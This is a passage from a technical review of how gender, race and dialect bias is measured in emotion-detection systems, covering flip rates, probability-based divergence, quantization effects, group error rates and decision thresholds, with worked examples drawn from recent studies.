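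*From Anger to Joy* (2025) extends the method to 110 nationalities and four models and reports significant differences between them. In its example, a model names anger as the emotion for "a big fight with my parents" when it answers as an American and sadness when it answers as a Zambian. Without probabilities, this difference could reflect anything from a near tie between the two emotions to a strong stereotype.

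GenderBench's *Isear* probe turns the method into a standard test, part of a collection of gender bias tests for language models. It has 7,332 items based on events from the same survey. For each event, the model imagines being a man, a woman or a non-binary person and picks one emotion from a fixed list. The result is the largest difference between any two genders in how often the model picks any one emotion:

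$$\text{max diff}=\max_{e}\left(\max_{g} r_{g,e}-\min_{g} r_{g,e}\right)$$

Here $r_{g,e}$ is the share of replies for gender $g$ that name emotion $e$. If anger makes up 10% of the replies for men, 8% for women and 6% for non-binary people, the difference for anger is 0.04. In the 2024 study, anger made up about 12% of the replies for men and 7% for women, which would give about 0.06.

The items are matched across genders, but the measure uses only group rates, so it misses changes in the emotion word that cancel out. The probe's description doesn't specify a decoding method. Under greedy decoding, even a tiny preference could produce a large result if the emotions are nearly tied.

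GenderBench lists zero as the result for a model that answers at random. The actual result would be slightly higher because it is the largest of many differences. With 7,332 items, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.01.

### Image captions with 26 emotions

A more recent study found almost no gender difference. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, written descriptions of pictures and asked how the person in each picture felt. They used 1,000 captions, plus a version of each with the gender swapped and another with no gender. The models could choose any number of emotions from a list of 26.

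Herbert and colleagues define an unbiased model as one that assigns each emotion equally often to men and women. They describe this as a baseline for measurement, not a claim about how men and women express emotions. A model can meet this standard even if many of its answers flip between paired captions, as long as the flips cancel out.

They ran a chi-square test for each emotion and model, comparing the number of labels for men and women with the numbers expected if gender made no difference. One model never used one of the emotions, leaving 155 tests. Only four have a p-value below 0.05: doubt/confusion for GPT-4o mini, pleasure for Mistral, and anticipation and sensitivity for Llama. Chance alone would produce about eight if the tests were independent and well suited to the data, and none of the four is significant after a Bonferroni correction.

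The low number may come partly from the test, which treats the two versions of each caption as unrelated. For an emotion that a model assigns to 20% of captions, the rates would have to differ by about 3.5 percentage points to reach significance. McNemar's test, which pairs the two versions, could detect a difference of 1 point if few labels flipped. The study is therefore better at ruling out large differences in the rates of common emotions than small ones.

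Several differences from the 2024 study could explain why the results disagree. Here the models judged another person instead of playing a role, the captions gave more context, and most of the models were newer. The longer lists may also matter, because if sadness slightly overtakes anger, a model that names one emotion changes its answer, while a model that lists both does not. Under greedy decoding, a small preference can still decide whether an emotion is listed. TinyLlama listed about 12 of the 26 emotions per caption, which suggests that it was not very selective.

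Herbert and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt isn't enough to reduce the bias meaningfully, so further training is needed. But Mistral, the model they tried to improve, initially had only one significant result out of 26. Adding a prompt example in which a man and a woman had the same emotions raised the number to five. In the workshop version of the study, further training lowered it to zero. But the retrained models never labeled a caption as anger, as Herbert and colleagues note, so their rates for that label were equal for men and women regardless of any underlying bias.

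### Personas that react to the news

In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four models (GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5) to adopt 12 personas of different races, genders and ages. As each persona, the models reacted to the same 300 false and 300 true headlines, with and without a note saying whether the headline was true. On each of six scales, they chose one of three labels, such as calm, neutral or angry. The study used a voting rule that makes these labels less dependent on near ties.

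The researchers collected all replies at temperature 0, with the three options in each of their six possible orders, and kept an answer only if at least four of the six replies agreed. To change a kept answer from "neutral" to "angry", a persona must therefore change the reply in at least two of the six orders. The rule removes many cases where the order of the options was enough to change the answer, and these are probably the cases with the smallest margins. A small preference could still have an effect, but only if it held across several orders.

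After the researchers excluded unreliable estimates, 92 comparisons between Black and White personas remained. Of these, 84 were statistically significant, and in 82 of them the Black personas got more negative labels. The result was similar for headlines unrelated to race, immigration or policing, where the median odds ratio was 0.59. If a White persona had a 50% chance of a label above a given level, an odds ratio of 0.59 would give a Black persona about a 37% chance. Random variation is unlikely to explain such a consistent direction. As in the 2024 study, the models were playing a role, so the result shows stereotypes in how they portray people rather than errors in reading emotions.

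Labels can stop being informative when a model almost always chooses the same one. After learning that a headline was false, Claude chose "mentally sharp" 99.4% of the time. On this scale and three others, only three to nine of the 300 headlines got different labels for different personas, too few for a reliable estimate. The probabilities behind those labels could still differ by race, so equal labels here are weak evidence of equal treatment.

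### Probabilities and answers on the same test

Few studies of emotion words report the probabilities, but some recent studies of medical questions and job classification compare both measures. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compared the flip rate with measures that use the probability of every answer option. One of these is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities for the two inputs and $M$ is their average, then

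$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The sum runs over the answer options $k$. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two inputs have no possible answers in common. For yes-or-no questions, it behaves quite differently from the flip rate:

| Probability of "yes" | Does the answer flip? | Score gap | JSD |
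|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | No | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

The first pair, an example from Yang and colleagues, has a shift that the flip rate misses. Its score gap is five times the second pair's, and its divergence is about 70 times the second pair's. Like the mean absolute gap, the divergence doesn't show the direction of the shift.

Yang and colleagues found that measures calculated from the probabilities for each pair detected effects much more reliably than flip rates did. They also showed why both need a baseline. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions flipped 14.9% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, but just paraphrasing a sentence flipped 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, so the flips are not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

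They then reexamined an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The same approach did find a small but clear gender bias in a separate test, where models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. That test used a regression that keeps the direction of each shift, which the divergence discards.

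*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge in current models. It tested how personal details affect a model's choice between two people in medical allocation. The caregiver detail shifted DeepSeek V4 Flash's probability of choosing Person B more than any other detail shifted any model's, but it flipped only 19% of DeepSeek's choices to Person B, compared with 81% of GPT-5-mini's. The paper's explanation is that DeepSeek's probability often started further below 0.5. GPT-5-mini would therefore appear far more sensitive to the detail than DeepSeek if only flip rates were reported, even though DeepSeek had the larger average shift.

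### Flips in compressed models

Small changes to the model can also flip answers near a tie. Developers often compress a model by quantization, which stores its numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compressed ten models with five methods each and compared the resulting 50 models with the originals on 13 sets of questions about social bias, none of which tests emotion detection. The sets include BBQ questions where the text doesn't say which person the answer applies to, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

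For the nine sets with fixed answer options, Hua and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the token probabilities for each option and chose the option with the highest mean, instead of letting the models write a reply. This is argmax again, so the flip condition for emotion labels also applies to answer options. Here, though, the prompt stays the same and the model changes.

On BBQ and on a test of word associations, 13% to 14% of answers flipped even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly. The highest figure, 21%, comes from a set of conversations in which the models wrote free text and a safety classifier judged whether it was biased. Some of those flips may be errors by the classifier, which was unreliable at detecting changes in bias on two of the other free-text sets.

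Answers that flip in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving the overall score unchanged even though the flips can affect groups differently. In the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the share of biased BBQ answers fell by 10.3% for questions about short people and rose by 7% for questions about men.

Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty with normalized entropy, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely:

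$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. On BBQ, the values cluster around 0.63, which is what the formula gives for three options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The models gave almost no probability to the option saying that nobody can tell, so many of these questions must have been close to a tie between the two people, which fits the high flip rate. Entropy is only a rough guide to the margin, though. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give 0.61, almost the same value, but a margin of 0.2 instead of zero.

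To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues also trained models to be less certain before compressing them, and more answers flipped. They don't treat this as proof, because the training may have changed other things. Models compressed to 4 bits per number had 4 to 6 times as many significant changes in their bias scores as models compressed to 8 bits.

An emotion detector built on a chat model would have the same problem when two emotions are nearly tied. Compressing the model could change the answer from "anger" to "sadness" for a sentence about one person but not for the matching sentence about another. A paired test would then show a flip that the original model didn't have, even if the score gap between the two sentences had barely changed. Developers who compress a detector after testing it for bias should test the compressed version too.

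## Error rates on posts, speech and faces with known emotions

To test whether a detector is less accurate on one group's own words, voices or faces, researchers need real posts, recordings or photos from each group, labeled with the emotions they express. A paired test cannot show this difference. For example, a man's post often contains no word that marks him as a man, so the test has no word to swap.

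### Error rates by group

Suppose a detector labels posts as angry or not angry, and 200 of 1,000 posts by men are angry, compared with 400 of 1,000 posts by women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Angry posts labeled angry (true positives, TP) | 150 | 300 |
| Angry posts missed (false negatives, FN) | 50 | 100 |
| Other posts labeled angry (false positives, FP) | 80 | 60 |
| Other posts labeled not angry (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 540 |
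| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The measures in the last three rows are

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{FNR}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The false positive rate is the share of non-angry posts that the detector wrongly labels angry. The false negative rate is the share of angry posts that it misses. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is 1 minus the false negative rate. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "angry" labels that are correct. With several emotions, researchers calculate each measure for one emotion at a time and treat all the others as "not that emotion".

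In the example, the detector makes errors at the same rates for both groups, but its F1 is 0.09 higher for women. Women wrote more angry posts, so a larger share of the "angry" labels on their posts is correct. A gap in F1 can therefore come from a difference in how often the groups express an emotion.

All three are class-level measures, and they hold only for the threshold or other rule that produced the labels.

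### Posts tagged by their writers

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It used data from TalkLife, a social media platform where users tag each post with their mood. The full dataset has 6,633,562 posts by 316,387 users. Smirnov and colleagues kept posts that had one of 16 mood tags and were written by users who had given their gender as male or female. After they removed very short and very long posts, 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 users remained.

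The researchers tested 18 systems: six classifiers based on small language models, three dictionaries that score texts by the words they contain, and nine chat models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The systems produced different kinds of output, so the researchers compared them using three labels, positive, negative and neutral. For example, they counted joy as positive and anger, fear, sadness and disgust as negative. The dictionary VADER gives scores from −1 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.05 or above as positive and −0.05 or below as negative. The chat models chose one of the three labels directly. An angry post that a system labeled sad would count as correct, because both emotions are negative.

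The systems made more errors on men's posts than on women's. The researchers compared how often each of the nine systems in the pre-registered analysis confused positive with negative. Men's posts had significantly higher error rates in all 18 combinations of system and sentiment, and in 115 of 144 combinations of system and mood tag. Women's posts never had significantly higher error rates. The chat models, which were not part of the pre-registered plan, followed the same pattern.

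To express the size of the gap, Smirnov and colleagues calculated how much more emotion a system would appear to find in women's posts than in men's if both groups expressed it equally often. If $e$ is the error rate for women and $e+\Delta$ the rate for men, the result is

$$\hat{k}=\frac{1-e}{1-(e+\Delta)}-1$$

This factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the system and mood tag combinations and reached about 50% in the most extreme cases. Averaged over all systems, it was 24% for "excited", 17% for "furious" and 16% for "lonely", but 5% for "angry" and 4% for "annoyed". If a system recognized 60% of women's excited posts, a factor of 24% would mean it recognized about 48% of men's.

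The formula compares a group of only women with a group of only men. Most real comparisons involve mixed groups, where the effect is smaller. With the same recognition rates, a drop in the share of women from 60% to 50% would change the apparent amount of excitement by only about 2%.

Smirnov and colleagues report results for only one set of cut-offs per system, so we don't know how much the choice affects the gap. But a badly placed cut-off is unlikely to explain all of it. Moving the boundary between positive and negative lowers the error rate on one kind of post and raises it on the other. The systems made more errors for men on both kinds, which suggests that they separate men's positive and negative posts less well. The cut-offs matter more for posts that a system labels neutral. If men's scores lie closer to zero, a narrower neutral band could recover many of the emotions the system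 missed.

Human readers also made more errors on men's texts. In enISEAR, a collection of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, five people read each description with its emotion word removed and guessed the emotion. The majority answer was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Smirnov and colleagues suspect that classifiers learn such human errors from their training data. Alternatively, men's texts may contain fewer clues to the emotion, which would affect both people and machines. The dictionaries' results fit this second explanation, since dictionaries don't learn from annotated posts but still did worse on men's.

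### Speech and the 1/n rule

In speech, the gender gap depends heavily on the emotion and the recordings. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 emotion detectors on six collections of English or Mandarin recordings. The detectors gave each recording a probability for every emotion. The researchers accepted every emotion with a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of emotions, instead of using argmax to pick only the most probable one. Each emotion would have a probability of exactly 1/n if all emotions were equally likely.

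The rule can label a sample with more than one emotion. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), the benchmark the study builds on, gives an example with probabilities of 0.2 for neutral, 0.35 for anger, 0.35 for sadness and 0.1 for happiness. The labels are anger and sadness, because both are above 0.25. Argmax would give only one of the two, although they are tied.

The two rules can also disagree about whether a pair of recordings differs, as in these made-up examples:

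| Recording | Anger | Sadness | Neutral | Happiness | Argmax | 1/n rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Anger | Anger, sadness |
| B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Sadness | Anger, sadness |
| C | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | Anger | Anger |

Argmax gives A and B different labels, but the 1/n rule gives them the same two labels. A and C get the same label from argmax but different labels from the 1/n rule. Under the 1/n rule, the labels change only when a score crosses 1/n, regardless of the margin between the top two emotions.

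That threshold falls as the number of emotions grows. An anger score of 0.2 counts as a prediction of anger when there are eight emotions and the threshold is 0.125, but not when there are four and the threshold is 0.25. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) applies the 1/n rule only to detectors that predict how raters' votes are distributed. It uses a threshold of 0.5 for detectors that make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each emotion. Error rates from the two types of detector are therefore not directly comparable.

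Averaged over all emotions, F1 was slightly higher for women in most of the detectors that Lin and colleagues tested, but the gaps for individual emotions were much larger. In a collection of Mandarin podcasts, F1 was about 29 percentage points higher for women on happiness and about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech. In an English podcast collection with the same emotion categories, these gaps were about 2 and 3 points.

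Lin and colleagues trace the gaps mainly to the training data. Detectors tended to have a higher F1 on an emotion for whichever gender showed that emotion more often in the training recordings. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 in the four acted collections and from 0.22 to 0.62 in the two podcast collections.

However, some of this correlation may come from how F1 is calculated. In the acted collections, the researchers compared the emotions of men and women over the whole dataset, including the test recordings. If women express happiness more often in the test recordings, their F1 for happiness will be higher even when the error rates are equal, as in the example with angry posts. Gaps in true and false positive rates, which Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) report alongside F1 in *EMO-Debias*, avoid this problem. The correlation of 1.00 is also based on only four emotions.

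In more recent speech models, the size of the gender gap can depend heavily on the measure used. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested audio-capable language models on dialogue in English, Japanese and German. Given German speech and a transcript, Voxtral-Mini-3B was equally accurate for men and women overall. But its true positive rates for the seven emotions differed by gender by an average of 7.1 percentage points, so it must have done better for women on some emotions and better for men on others. Some of that difference may be noise, because each language had only about 500 test recordings per gender. For a rare emotion with 20 recordings per gender, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 16 points.

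A gap can also be small because a model is inaccurate for every group. Without a transcript, Ultravox-0.4 had the smallest average gender gap, 1.9 points, but it was right only 25% of the time. Adding the transcript raised its accuracy to 31% and its gap to 4.9 points.

### Faces and the effect of training data

In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) changed the training data, which gives stronger evidence about causes than a correlation does. They started with AffectNet, a large collection of face photos from the internet in which women make up 28% of the angry faces but 60% of the happy ones. They first balanced the genders within every emotion, then removed women or men from all emotions or from just one, and trained new classifiers on the resulting datasets.

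| Missing from the training photos | Recall measured for | Women's recall minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| All women | Average of all emotions | −6 points |
| All women | Anger | −24 points |
| Angry women only | Anger | −44 points |
| Angry men only | Anger | +47 points |
| Neutral women only | Neutral | −69 points |
| Neutral men only | Neutral | +76 points |

Removing only the angry women from the training data harmed recognition of women's anger more than removing all women did. This is probably because a classifier trained without any women has to apply what it learned from men's faces, while one trained on women in every class except anger can learn that a female face is evidence against anger.

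The gap arose mostly because recall for anger fell by up to 40 points for the missing group, while it rose by less than 10 for the other group. Milder imbalances had smaller effects in the same direction, so a classifier trained on the original AffectNet would probably miss women's anger more often than men's.

The photos had no gender labels, so another model estimated each person's gender from the face. That model is 92% to 98% accurate on other datasets, and its mistakes would probably make the measured gaps smaller than the true gaps.

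Studies of faces also use a measure that is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, sampled faces that two classifiers labeled with negative emotions and checked how many were smiling. The share was 23.4% for faces observers had described as White, 33% for Black faces and 37.7% for Southeast Asian faces. These are shares of the faces labeled negative, while a false positive rate would be the share of all smiling faces that were labeled negative. A group that smiled in more of the photos could have a higher share of smiles among its faces labeled negative even if the false positive rates were equal.

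### Anger in African American English

Dialect affects emotion detection even in texts that don't mention race. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half contained many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), such as the "be" in "I be out every Friday". Only African American annotators who speak the dialect set the correct labels for these tweets, because outsiders may misread playful exaggeration as hostility.

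SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets with few AAVE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini's false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on AAVE tweets, a larger ratio than SpanEmo's. But its average rate was only 12%, which implies very roughly 7% and 20% for the two groups, a much smaller gap in percentage points than SpanEmo's. GPT-4o mini also missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets.

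SpanEmo's figures depend on an unusually low threshold. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if its score was at least 0.05, so a tweet with an anger score of 0.06 counted as angry. A threshold of 0.5 would lower both false positive rates, and the gap between them could shrink or grow. The low threshold can't be the only cause of the disparity, because GPT-4o mini named the emotions directly and showed a similar disparity.

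The two sets of tweets differ in more than dialect. The researchers' measure of AAVE includes the n-word and compounds with "ass", and the detectors' anger labels were more strongly associated with such words than the African American annotators' anger labels were. The detectors may therefore be reacting largely to profanity. Someone whose friendly tweet is labeled as anger is affected the same way whether the cause is dialect or profanity, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix it.

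*How AI Fails* (2025) found that false positive rates for toxicity were higher for African American English than for standard English at every threshold. This was because almost all the standard English posts scored close to 0, while those in African American English had a median score of about 0.05 and a much wider spread. The same comparison for SpanEmo would show whether its anger gap depends on the threshold of 0.05.

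### How the threshold changes the gaps

As the threshold rises, the gaps between groups in false positives and false negatives can move in opposite directions. Suppose a detector tends to give women's posts higher anger scores than men's, whether or not the posts are angry, so that the share of non-angry posts scoring above a threshold $t$ is $(1-t)^2$ for women and $(1-t)^3$ for men, and the share of angry posts scoring below $t$ is $t^3$ for women and $t^2$ for men.

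| Threshold | False positives, women / men | Gap | False negatives, women / men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49.0% / 34.3% | 14.7 points | 2.7% / 9.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.5 | 25.0% / 12.5% | 12.5 points | 12.5% / 25.0% | 12.5 points |
| 0.7 | 9.0% / 2.7% | 6.3 points | 34.3% / 49.0% | 14.7 points |

The scores are the same in all three rows. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector's main problem is wrongly labeling women's posts as angry, and at 0.7 it is missing anger in men's posts. A developer who reported only false positives could make the detector look fairer just by raising the threshold.

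Alsayed (2026) reports this pattern in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*. As the threshold rose, the largest difference in false positive rates between groups fell towards zero, while the largest difference in false negative rates rose towards one. The experiment used a face recognition model to check whether two photos showed the same person, not to detect emotions. Alsayed divided the people into four groups by the first letter of their names, so these weren't real social groups.

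The fall in the false positive gap is unsurprising, because a very high threshold leaves hardly any false positives in any group. The false negative gap near one is harder to believe. It means that the model missed almost every match in one group and almost none in another, which is implausible for groups based on initials unless some had very few matches. It also conflicts with a table in the same paper that describes this gap as low and stable. The study therefore illustrates the effect of the threshold but is poor evidence of how large that effect usually is.

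Opposite gaps can also arise when the scores are equally reliable for both groups. If $p$ is the share of a group's posts that are angry, the error rates and the precision must satisfy an equation that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If $p$ differs between two groups, an imperfect detector can't have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a threshold of 0.50 gives the two groups similar precision, at 73.1% and 68.5%. But the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. By the equation, $p$ must be about 50% in the first group and 30% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 makes both error rates nearly equal,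 but two people with the same score can then get different labels because they belong to different groups.

### Why a gap does not isolate the group

Error rates are reliable only if the labels treated as correct are accurate. TalkLife's tags come from the writers, who know best how they felt, but a tag describes the writer's mood, which the text may not express. Someone may tag a post "lonely" and write only "Anyone awake?" If men do this more often, detectors will make more errors on their posts even when they correctly identify what the text expresses. Annotators avoid this problem by judging only what the text expresses, but they can misread people from other groups.

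The groups may also differ in topic, length, slang or how openly they express emotion. An error gap shows that a detector works less well for one group, which is reason enough to use it carefully. But the gap doesn't show how the same text would have scored if a member of the other group had written it, because no such text exists.

When texts come from templates, researchers can check how much of a gap in error rates between groups comes from differences in the texts. Wang and Song did this for hate speech. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly labeled 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of these 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group, the excess error rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. In contrast,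 another model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups.

The closest equivalent among the speech collections is CREMA-D, in which 91 actors spoke the same 12 sentences with six emotions. The nine main detectors that Lin and colleagues trained on it had an average F1 2.5 points higher for women than for men. That gap could come from differences in voice or acting, but not in wording.
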